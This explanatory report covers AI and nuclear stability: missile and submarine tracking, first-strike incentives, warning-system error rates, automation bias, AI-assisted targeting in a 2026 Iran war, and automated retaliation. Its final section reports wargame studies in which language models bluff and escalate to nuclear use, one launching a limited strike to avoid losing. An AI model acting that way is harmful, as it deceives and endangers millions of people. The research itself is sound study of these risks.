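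In a real attack, the launchers' chances of survival would not be independent. Camouflage that fools the attacker's software in one place may fool it everywhere, while an attacker who breaks the defender's codes could learn every launcher's position. In an extreme case, an average of five launchers would still survive, but the attack would have a 90 percent chance of destroying all 50, instead of 0.5 percent, and a 10 percent chance of destroying none, leaving the attacker to face the entire arsenal.

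Dependence can also hurt the attacker. The first explosion warns the other crews, who may move or fire, making them harder to hit. If exactly five launchers always escaped, the average number of escapes would again be five, but the attacker would have no chance of destroying every launcher.

An attacker would also struggle to measure its system's reliability. To be 95 percent confident that the system works at least 98 percent of the time, testers would need about 149 successes in a row. They would also have to test it against the enemy's real countermeasures, but Fetter and Sankaran (2024) point out in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that the enemy may not practise with all of these in peacetime. A long conventional war might give the attacker time to learn them, but the run-up to a nuclear war probably would not.

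### Tracking missiles on land

AI helps most with sorting surveillance data. Satellites and drones collect far more images and signals than human analysts can examine, and software can pick out likely launchers, though only from what the sensors have collected. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how drones could watch launchers persistently while algorithms combine several kinds of intelligence quickly enough to track them in near-real time.

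Satellites with ordinary cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, conditions that occur over land about 30 percent of the time. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of hourly weather at two American submarine bases and two bomber bases. All four would have been visible at once for only 64 of the year's 8,760 hours.

Radar works at night and through cloud, but good coverage has been expensive. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system of 21 radar satellites could image a given area at one-metre resolution 20 to 40 percent of the time. Raising this to 75 percent would have taken 88 satellites, and each one added would have cost roughly $1 billion. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds small radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each.

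Fetter and Sankaran estimate that such a small radar images about a hundredth of the area per orbit that the CBO's design would have covered. By that measure, replacing one large satellite would take about 100 small ones, costing $500 million to $1 billion. Although each small satellite costs at most a hundredth as much as a large one, the saving is therefore much smaller for a state that wants to watch a whole country. Still, they think hundreds or thousands of small radars could provide persistent coverage, which a rich state could probably afford.

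Aircraft and drones can carry radars closer to the ground, but they can't fly over a rival's territory in peacetime, and air defences can shoot them down in war. An intercontinental missile also takes about half an hour to arrive, and in that time a launcher driving at 50 kilometres an hour can travel 25 kilometres. The attacker would have to keep tracking the launcher and redirect the weapon in flight, or fire from much closer. AI might predict the launcher's route, but the crew could take another road.

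*Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (MacDonald, 2023) argues that current scholarship underestimates how hard mobile missiles are to track because it assumes that crews operate them poorly. It finds that simple changes in how crews operate the missiles can make them survivable today. *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li, 2007) was less reassuring about China's DF-31 missiles. It found that simple countermeasures might defeat the space radar the United States was then proposing, but that the size of the American arsenal still left the missiles' survival in doubt.

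### Decoys and disguise

A defender can also make its launchers harder to identify, either by building realistic decoys or by making the real launchers look like ordinary vehicles. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile intercontinental missile inside a vehicle that looked like a common articulated lorry. Fetter and Sankaran judge that even the sharpest satellite images would not have been enough to tell it apart from the hundreds of thousands of similar lorries on Soviet roads.

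Suppose 50 such launchers are hidden among 300,000 lorries, and software wrongly flags only one lorry in a thousand. The software would then give the attacker about 300 false targets along with any launchers it found. Making it less sensitive would reduce the false targets but miss more launchers, and the strike fails if even one is missed.

AI can also help the defender. An attacker may try to locate launchers and command posts by their radio signals, and generative AI could produce fake transmissions that are hard to tell from real ones. Fetter and Sankaran think it would be fairly cheap to deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for every authentic one. These fakes would seriously hinder an attacker relying on radio signals, but they offer little protection if a spy or a hacked maintenance record gives away the real locations. Disguise may also turn civilian traffic into a target and make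 an arms-control treaty harder to verify.

### Submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest targets because the sea hides them from most sensors. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the surface waves made by a shallow, fast submarine if their operators already know where to look. According to Fetter and Sankaran, a submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres produces no detectable surface waves.

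Sound remains the main way to find a submerged submarine. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) explains that passive sonar, which only listens, must pick out a faint signal from a noisy ocean. A wide search may involve millions of decisions an hour about whether a sound is a submarine. If software made a million such decisions an hour and falsely reported a submarine in one of every 100,000, it would produce ten false alarms an hour. Setting it to produce fewer false alarms would make it miss more real submarines. Better processing can improve this trade-off but cannot remove it. Submarines are now so quiet that they occasionally collide, as a British and a French missile submarine did in the Atlantic in 2009.

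The submarine also moves, so it may enter water the searcher has already covered. In the standard model of random search, covering an area equal to the whole search zone gives a 63 percent chance of finding a submarine. Covering three times that area gives a 95 percent chance. If the chance of finding each of ten submarines is 95 percent, the chance of finding all ten is only 60 percent, even with no false alarms.

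The attacker must then follow each submarine until the strike. If the attacker loses contact with a submarine moving at 5 knots, the submarine could be anywhere within about 270 square kilometres after one hour and about 2,400 square kilometres after three. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online forum post, notes that an attacker would have to use warheads from a limited stock on large stretches of ocean.

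The United States has an advantage against Russian and Chinese missile submarines, which operate fairly close to home and must leave ports near American allies. But Russia and China can protect those waters with aircraft, mines, surface ships and their own attack submarines. The US Atlantic and Pacific fleets had 96 attack submarines in 1985 and only 50 in 2022, and those submarines would have many other jobs in a war. Stefanick expects new sensors and underwater drones to protect missile submarines more than they threaten them, because a defender can more easily install and maintain equipment near its own coast.

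Recent developments have not overturned that judgement. *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, August 2026) reports that the US Navy tested sonar using AI at the multinational Rim of the Pacific exercise, but detecting a submarine in an exercise is much easier than following a whole fleet through waters defended by an enemy. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) concludes that, for now, physics keeps the seas far from transparent.

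Even a large fleet of underwater drones might not make up for the shortage of attack submarines. In *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026), Bruce Jones of Brookings says physics limits the range, speed and amount of communication with them. A drone that finds a submarine but can't report it promptly is of little use in a coordinated strike. The US Navy's large Orca drone is also about five years late.

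### Silos and command posts

Silos do not move, so AI adds little to finding them, and the threat to them comes mainly from accurate warheads. Lieber and Press argue that accuracy could also let an attacker use nuclear weapons with almost no fallout, which might make a leader more willing to consider a first strike. But if the victim can launch on warning, the attacker may destroy hundreds of empty silos.

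The attacker therefore needs surprise and must hit widely scattered targets almost simultaneously. Its chances are best before a crisis prompts the defender to move missiles onto the roads, submarines out of port and bombers to other airfields. Fetter and Sankaran warn that good surveillance could be dangerous even if it can't track launchers after they leave their bases. An attacker that sees crews preparing to leave may think this is its last chance to destroy their weapons.

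Attacking command posts might be easier than destroying every missile, since a missile is harmless if nobody can order its launch. AI might help an attacker find weaknesses in the computers and links that carry launch orders, and one successful intrusion could disable many weapons at once. But the attacker would have to know about every backup link and every officer with authority to fire. Satellites are also making communications harder to cut. With 30,000 communication satellites in low orbit, about two dozen would be high above the horizon at any point on earth, and their owner could replace losses.

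### Missile defence

An attacker could tolerate a few surviving missiles if its defences could shoot them down. If five survive, each with one warhead, and the defence has an 80 percent chance of stopping each warhead, there is a 33 percent chance that none gets through. A large arsenal would leave far more warheads to stop. Rethink Priorities' *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike?* (2019) estimated that 450 to 1,240 Russian warheads would survive an American attack, and 990 to 1,500 American warheads would survive a Russian one. Even if a defence stopped 90 percent of the 450 warheads in the lowest estimate, 45 would get through.

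President Trump's Golden Dome programme began in January 2025 with the goal of stopping missile attacks from any opponent, but its present aims are narrower. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the general in charge said in September that the priority was "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack". The first stage would connect existing systems by 2028, and a second would add new technology by 2035. The general put the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system meeting the original goal would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years.

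Most of Golden Dome is still far from proven. The first large tests checked software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Space-based interceptors have passed ground tests, and flight tests are due to start in 2027. Senate appropriators cut the programme's $17 billion request in a draft bill in November 2026 (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*).

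Even a limited missile defence may alarm a rival. Golden Dome's first stage could not stop a full Russian or Chinese attack, but a state planning a first strike would need to stop only the missiles it had failed to destroy. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2023) describes Beijing's fear that American missile defences could make Chinese retaliation impossible. That fear is about what those defences might become, so today's test results do little to relieve it.

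### When striking first looks better than waiting

Even a first strike that would fail can be dangerous if leaders believe it would work. Suppose a leader thinks there is a probability *q* that the opponent is about to attack. Striking first brings a loss of *L*1, which includes retaliation by whatever survives, and being struck first brings a loss of *L*2. Waiting brings no loss if no attack comes, so the expected loss from waiting is *q* × *L*2. Striking first looks better when *L*1 is less than that, which means when *q* is greater than *L*1/*L*2.

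When both sides have secure arsenals, a country that strikes first suffers nearly as much destruction as one that is struck first. If the loss from striking first (*L*1) is 95 and the loss from being struck first (*L*2) is 100, a leader would have to be more than 95 percent sure that an attack was coming before striking first looked better. If *L*1 is as large as *L*2, striking first never looks better.

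Now suppose country A believes that AI would let it destroy most of country B's weapons. A expects less retaliation, so its *L*1 falls to, say, 40, and its threshold drops from 95 to 40 percent. If A strikes first, B may lose its means of retaliation and be at A's mercy, so B's *L*2 might rise to 150. With its *L*1 still at 95, B's threshold would fall to 63 percent. Each side may then raise its estimate of *q*, because it knows the other has less reason to wait.

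None of this requires the technology to work. If A's software fails, A's true loss from striking first is still 95, but A will have made its decision using 40. B may also feel threatened even if A privately has no confidence in the system. A can't easily reassure B, because proving that the system doesn't work would reveal military secrets, and B might suspect a trick.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Impact on Strategic Stability* (2018) reports that some Chinese strategists, like some Western scholars, already think the United States might be able to destroy all of China's nuclear forces in a first strike.

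The formula leaves out much of what leaders can do, such as dispersing their weapons or calling the other government. It also counts only expected losses, while a leader might refuse to kill millions of people based only on a probability. In the early 1960s, at least one White House official believed the United States could carry out a reliable first strike, but Kennedy did not order one. The formula is more useful for showing whether a belief makes a first strike more or less attractive than for predicting when a leader would attack.

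### Large and small arsenals

Much of Glaser's disagreement with Lieber and Press depends on whose arsenal they mean. *Variable MADness*, a commentary on the debate, quotes Glaser's argument that modest spending on retaliatory forces can offset very large spending on offence. His argument concerns "economically and technically capable superpowers". A superpower can add submarines, launchers and decoys faster than an opponent can learn to find them, but a poorer state may not be able to.

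SIPRI expects large, varied arsenals to remain fairly secure in the near term, while smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. Ten launchers are much easier to destroy than 200. But the risk also depends on the opponent. North Korea faces the United States, which has satellites, accurate missiles and a huge arsenal. Pakistan's main rival is India, which has far fewer means of finding and destroying scattered launchers. SIPRI notes that even with AI, an attacker needs substantial conventional or nuclear forces to destroy hardened and dispersed targets.

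China is responding by building more weapons. SIPRI thinks one probable reason is concern that advanced American conventional forces, which are likely to become more autonomous, could threaten China's deterrent. More launchers would help China even if American tracking improved. In the earlier table, an attacker with a 98 percent chance of destroying each launcher has a 36 percent chance of destroying all of them if there are 50, but only a 2 percent chance if there are 200.

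The drawback is that rivals respond too. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) warned that better tracking would feed arms races for this reason. Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) describes the United States, China and Russia as upgrading their arsenals to close perceived gaps in their deterrents. Larger arsenals make a disarming strike harder, but Acton argues in *Technology, Doctrine, and the Risk of Nuclear War* that build-ups also increase tension between nuclear-armed states.

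The smaller states have fewer options. India may have begun to put warheads on a submarine, and North Korea paraded a submarine missile in 2017. A submarine can hide better than a truck, but a state with only one or two can't always keep one at sea, and its crew needs a dependable way to receive orders. Delegating launch authority, as Pakistan did in 1999, offers some protection against an attack on the leadership but weakens control.

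States may also turn to AI to protect a weak deterrent. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that governments with less confidence in their second-strike capability are more likely to use AI in dangerous ways. A government that fears losing its leaders in the opening minutes of a war might automate its warning system or delegate launch authority in advance. It could do this because it believed, even wrongly, that a rival's AI could find all its missiles.

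## Does AI shorten or lengthen the time leaders have to decide?

A government that fears a disarming strike may have to decide very quickly whether to fire its own missiles, and it may turn to AI for help. Software that detects a missile launch sooner could give a leader minutes more to think. But armies can also use AI to fight conventional wars faster, which could leave a leader on the losing side with hours or days less for earlier decisions, before anyone has used a nuclear weapon.

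### From detection to decision

Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, writes that leaders might have days or weeks to consider using nuclear weapons in some situations, but "mere minutes" if they mean to launch on warning. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and the leader has only part of that time to decide. Satellites or radars must first detect the launch, officers must judge whether it is real, and someone must reach the leader and explain the options. The leader's order must then reach the missile crews early enough for their missiles to leave their silos before the enemy warheads land.

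Suppose a state has 30 minutes to respond to an attack. If detection and assessment take 5 minutes, the briefing takes 5, and sending and carrying out the order takes 8, the leader has 12 minutes to decide. If AI cut detection and assessment to 1 minute, the leader would have 16.

| Flight time of the enemy missile | Time to decide | Time to decide with faster assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 12 minutes | 16 minutes |
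| 20 minutes | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 15 minutes | None | 1 minute |

The half-hour flight time is the only real figure in this example. Still, AI cannot change how long a missile takes to arrive, so an opponent that fires from closer range can take away more time than software saves. Neighbours such as India and Pakistan are so close that they have almost nothing to gain from faster assessment.

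For states further apart, the extra minutes could matter. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that faster recognition of a launch could "buy back time" for deliberate reasoning instead of snap judgement. Messmer, an analyst at the London think tank Chatham House, likewise suggests in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) that AI in early-warning systems could give leaders more time to decide and de-escalate.

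However, the minutes saved in the table come from the officers who check the warning. Cutting their check from 5 minutes to 1 leaves the leader more time to decide, but the officers have less chance to notice a mistake. The change is worthwhile only if the software catches errors at least as well as the officers did in 5 minutes.

The opposing argument is that if AI helps one side in a conventional war find and destroy targets much faster, the other may fear losing its army or its leaders before it can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that this fear could push states towards launch on warning or giving commanders advance authority to launch. It also gives reasons to doubt that states would do this. Nuclear-armed states already plan for conventional defeat, and leaders and militaries both dislike giving up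 control of their most destructive weapons.

Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, thinks the risks of greatly speeding up nuclear decisions probably outweigh the benefits. He wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command, control and communications systems. Kristensen and Korda think many of these states already use AI, though perhaps only in supporting roles. Nobody outside these governments has seen AI lengthen or shorten a real nuclear decision.

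Changing the launch posture would give leaders far more time to decide than any software could. A state that is prepared to absorb an attack before retaliating does not have to decide within half an hour. In a declaration quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, Nobel laureates ask nuclear-armed states to allow more time to judge whether information is reliable. States whose missiles could be destroyed in a first strike would find it hard to wait.

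### How much does an alarm prove?

Suppose a warning system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1 percent of the periods without one. Suppose also that the chance of an attack in any given period is 1 in 10,000. A million periods would contain about 100 attacks, and the system would detect about 99 of them. It would also give about 1,000 false alarms in the other 999,900 periods. Only about 99 of 1,099 alarms, or 9 percent, would be real.

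In a crisis, the chance of attack before any alarm might be 1 in 100. A million such periods would contain 10,000 attacks. The same system would detect 9,900 of them and give 990 false alarms, so an alarm would now mean about a 91 percent chance of attack.

If *p* is the chance of an attack before taking the alarm into account, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is real is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

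| Situation | Chance of attack before the alarm | False-alarm rate | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 9% |
| Peacetime, better software | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 50% |
| Crisis | 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 91% |
| Crisis, more false alarms | 1 in 100 | 1% | 50% |

Better software would help most by reducing false alarms, because raising the detection rate from 99 to 100 percent would leave the peacetime figure at about 9 percent.

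The last row may be the most realistic for a crisis. Armed forces move more aircraft, hold more exercises and fire more missiles when tension is high, so a system that works well in peacetime may make more mistakes in a crisis. Messmer identifies this difference between peacetime and crisis data as a central difficulty. There are hardly any real nuclear attacks to learn from, so developers would have to train the software on simulations, and nobody could be sure that its error rates would hold in a real crisis.

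More time is valuable when it lets a leader check an alarm against a second, independent sensor. Suppose a satellite gives an alarm in a crisis, and a radar with the same error rates detects nothing when it should be able to detect the missiles. The chance of attack falls from 91 percent to about 9 percent. But a ground radar can't detect a distant missile until the missile rises above the horizon, so the leader must have time to wait for its reading. The sensors' errors must also be independent. If the same software interprets data from both, a single flaw could produce two false alarms that appear to confirm each other.

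### Petrov and the five missiles

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead of an attack. According to Messmer, he doubted that the United States would attack with only five missiles, and he knew that the system was new and relatively untested. He was right, as the system had mistaken unusual sunbeams passing through clouds for missiles. Petrov later received an official reprimand for not following protocol.

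Petrov's first reason shows how much context can add. The crisis alarm above had a 91 percent chance of being a real attack, or odds of ten to one. If only one real attack in 100 would begin with five missiles, while half of all false alarms would look that small, the odds shift by a factor of 50, to five to one against an attack, and the chance that it is real falls to 17 percent. Petrov could reach this conclusion without more satellite data because he had an idea of how a nuclear war would probably start. A programmer could give software the same rule, but would have to think of it beforehand.

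Had Petrov reported an attack, the Soviet leadership would still have had to decide whether to launch, and we don't know what it would have done. His case also doesn't prove that people reliably catch such errors. He had reason to distrust a new system, but an officer using software that had performed well for years might not.

Software can also mislead leaders before any alarm sounds. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that assessed the risk of an American first strike. Officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm their suspicions. Its bias contributed to a scare later in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces in response to the NATO exercise Able Archer. In the worked example, a program that wrongly raised the estimated chance of attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 would make the same false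 alarm look 91 percent likely to be real instead of 9 percent.

### Do people trust the machine too much?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested automation bias with a simpler military task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to say whether aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. After five practice rounds, each person saw ten partly hidden aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds each. In most rounds, respondents then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had finished testing and training.

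People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to follow its advice. The estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among beginners. But switching was sometimes the right choice, so these figures measure reliance on AI more than error. People also switched more often after advice from a fully trained human analyst than from a fully tested algorithm, so they do not defer only to machines.

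A later experiment, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), measured errors directly. It gave the task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In rounds where respondents could check the answer themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials, against 9.0 percent for the public. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public.

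Both groups rejected correct AI advice far more often than they followed wrong advice, doing so in about 45 percent of trials. Some may simply have been confident in their first answer. Kahn and colleagues suggest that training helped the cadets resist bad advice, but they did not test this. The cadets had also done much better in the practice rounds, but they were still less likely to follow wrong advice after the researchers adjusted for that.

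Military crews have trusted software both too much and too little. In 2003, American Patriot crews relied on a system that misidentified friendly aircraft, and two accidents killed three people. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. Telling officers to be more sceptical of software would have helped in 2003 but could have made things worse in 1988.

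None of these experiments reproduced the conditions of a nuclear warning. Respondents faced no consequences for a wrong answer, and the advice was wrong often enough to keep them alert. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An early-warning system that has worked for years could therefore be especially hard to doubt when it makes a mistake.

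### Maven and the speed of the Iran war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 provides evidence about the pace of conventional war. US forces used the Maven Smart System, decision-support software made by the American company Palantir. According to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), the system combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and electronic communications into a single picture. It can also identify the unit best placed to strike a target and propose how to strike it.

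Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. According to Klare, the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, an average of about 340 a day. Kahn and colleagues report that Maven got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. They also say that in earlier use, 20 people with Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000 support staff.

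Maven does not explain all of this speed, because the United States also had enough aircraft and missiles to strike that many targets, and planners can prepare the opening attacks of a war in advance. The role of language models is even less clear. Klare reports that commanders could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, with Maven to generate and rank lists of targets. The New York Times (2026) says Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

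Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the Middle East, said AI helped leaders make decisions "faster than the enemy can react". That speed was a military advantage against Iran, but Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the war did not show how a nuclear-armed government would respond. Such a government might lose hundreds of military sites in a day, including some shared with its nuclear forces, and would have little time to work out whether the attacker was trying to disarm it.

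### What happened at Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. According to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026), a preliminary US military inquiry found that the United States had carried out the attack, which killed at least 175 people, most of them children. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths. The Associated Press (2026) found that the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame more than 120 days after the strike. The Pentagon had still not published its findings by late October.

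Most accounts agree that the intelligence was out of date. The school had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence maps did not show that it had become civilian. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. But according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reviewers who did not compare these with older images had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

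Accounts differ on what AI contributed to the error. Semafor's sources blamed people, and officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review as saying that overreliance on AI had contributed, along with old intelligence, old images and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes those findings, but its headline assigns AI more of the blame than they do. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. The retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision.

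These accounts are compatible. An old record could have listed the site as military, Maven could have turned that record into a recommended target, and an officer could have approved it. A slower process might still have missed the mistake, because someone would have had to ask for newer images.

CNN's reporting on the Minab school strike makes it harder to blame automation bias. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The targeting platform itself contained such alerts. If the sources are right, the officials' mistake was to disregard the software's warnings. Requiring a human to approve each target would not prevent this if that person was in too much of a hurry to check the intelligence.

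US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This is a sensible use of AI because software can compare old and new images much faster than people can. But it will make strikes safer only if commanders are willing to delay them when the software finds a discrepancy. In a strike on a nuclear-armed state, a building with an outdated record might be a warhead store, and that state would have little reason to assume the strike was a mistake.

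### Automated retaliation

The most extreme response to a shortage of time is to prepare a nuclear launch that no leader has to order. The Soviet Union came close to this during the Cold War with a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Once someone turned it on, it monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear explosion using radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors. If it detected one and found no working communications link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. In most accounts, rockets would then have transmitted the launch order, but experts disagree about how the system worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

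Perimeter kept some role for humans and did not need modern AI. It may even have given leaders more time to decide, because a leader who is confident that retaliation will follow even if the capital is destroyed has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. Perimeter also required signs of an actual nuclear explosion, so a false warning caused by sunlight on clouds could not have triggered it.

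Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need its own automated system because newer missiles leave too little time to respond. But such a system could malfunction or be hacked. The officer in the bunker would also have to decide whether to start a nuclear attack with very little information and nobody to consult. A larger submarine force would provide similar assurance of retaliation while reducing these risks, though not every state can afford one.

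### Do automated threats work?

A state could also use automation to make an aggressive threat more believable. A threat of nuclear war against another nuclear-armed state is hard to believe because carrying it out would invite retaliation. In theory, a leader who handed the decision to a computer would be like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window, so that the other driver has to swerve.

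Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three experiments in Britain, two with members of the public (800 and about 1,060 people) and one with 117 Members of Parliament. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. In one version, Vladimir Putin explicitly threatens a nuclear attack but keeps control of the launch. In another, an AI system will automatically launch a nuclear attack if Russian sensors detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft.

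In the first experiment, the automated threat raised the public's average estimate of the chance of a Russian nuclear launch by about 12 percentage points compared with the human-controlled threat. The share strongly opposed to crossing Putin's red line rose from 10.9 to 20 percent. The second experiment omitted the statement that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. People still found the automated threat more believable, but its effect on their willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant.

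The MPs, by contrast, put the chance of a nuclear launch at about 39 percent in both cases, yet were about 9 points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) suggest in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that the MPs may have been less certain of their estimates when they could not bargain with the decision-maker, and call the effects of 9 to 13 points "meaningful but modest".

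In the scenario, respondents also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. Proving this would be the hardest problem for a real government making such a threat, because showing an enemy the software could reveal its weaknesses. The government would also have a reason to bluff, since a false claim might bring the same benefit without the danger. Schwartz and Horowitz accept these objections but think that even partial belief might make an opponent hesitate. They still urge NATO countries not to build such systems.

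Suppose an automated launch system checks for an attack once a day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per check. Over a 30-day crisis, it would have about a 3 percent chance of launching by mistake. If it checked once an hour with the same error rate, the chance would be about 51 percent. The opponent could give in completely and still suffer a nuclear attack. If both sides automated their threats, neither side's leaders could back down.

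## What do wargames with people and language models show?

Researchers can't experiment on a real nuclear crisis, so they use wargames, in which players act as governments or commanders in an invented crisis. Since 2024, some researchers have given every role to large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In these games, the models often threaten to use nuclear weapons and sometimes use them, but their choices depend heavily on the rules of the game and the wording of the instructions.

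### How a simulated crisis works

A game starts with a briefing on which state each player leads, what forces both sides have and what the dispute is about. The players then choose from a list of actions ranging from concessions to nuclear attack. Many designers order the list by severity, following the American strategist Herman Kahn, who described an "escalation ladder" of 44 rungs in 1965. After each turn, a referee or a program works out the results and briefs the players again. Some games have a winner, while others only score how violent the players' choices were.

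*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, in a wargame and scored how escalatory their choices were. According to Elbaum and Panter, who reused the design in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), one model at a time played eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing among 27 actions. Scores ranged from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

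In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a US-China wargame with no nuclear options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the scenario changed. Most later studies have had no human players for comparison.

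### Payne's 21 nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the games that most of the headlines were about. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models played each other six times, and each model also played itself once. The two fictional countries loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had more nuclear warheads, and State Beta had the larger army.

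Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced its intended action and then chose an action. The two did not have to match, so a model could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, which Payne numbered from complete surrender (−95) to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities (1,000). The models saw only the descriptions, not the numbers. Usually, the side that chose the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two numbers. A lead of five points won the game outright.

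Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve ended after 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at that point won.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Reached 450 (limited nuclear use) or higher | Reached 850 (threat against cities) or higher | Reached 1,000 (all-out nuclear war) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 |
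| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2, both through simulated accidents |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 |

The wins exclude games in which a model played against itself. The last three columns count each of those games twice, once for each side.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2 the most. Without one, it usually said it would show restraint and did, while its rivals took territory. Its highest action in each game had a median score of 175, which means moving tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, the median was 900. In a contest over mining rights, GPT-5.2 was behind on the fifteenth and last turn. It reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", launched a limited nuclear strike and won. In another game, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint and predicted that it would launch a conventional offensive that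 turn, but GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear one.

Luck probably doesn't explain this change. Against Claude, GPT-5.2 lost all three games without a deadline and won all three with one. If deadlines made no difference and it would have won three of the six games anyway, the chance of that exact pattern would be 1 in 20. But the games with deadlines also had more frightening briefings, including one about an imminent enemy nuclear attack and another in which defeat would destroy the player's government. Payne thinks the deadlines explain the change, but accepts that he can't fully separate the two effects. The mining contest supports his view, because it had a deadline but no threat to the state's survival, and GPT-5.2 still reached nuclear use in both of its games.

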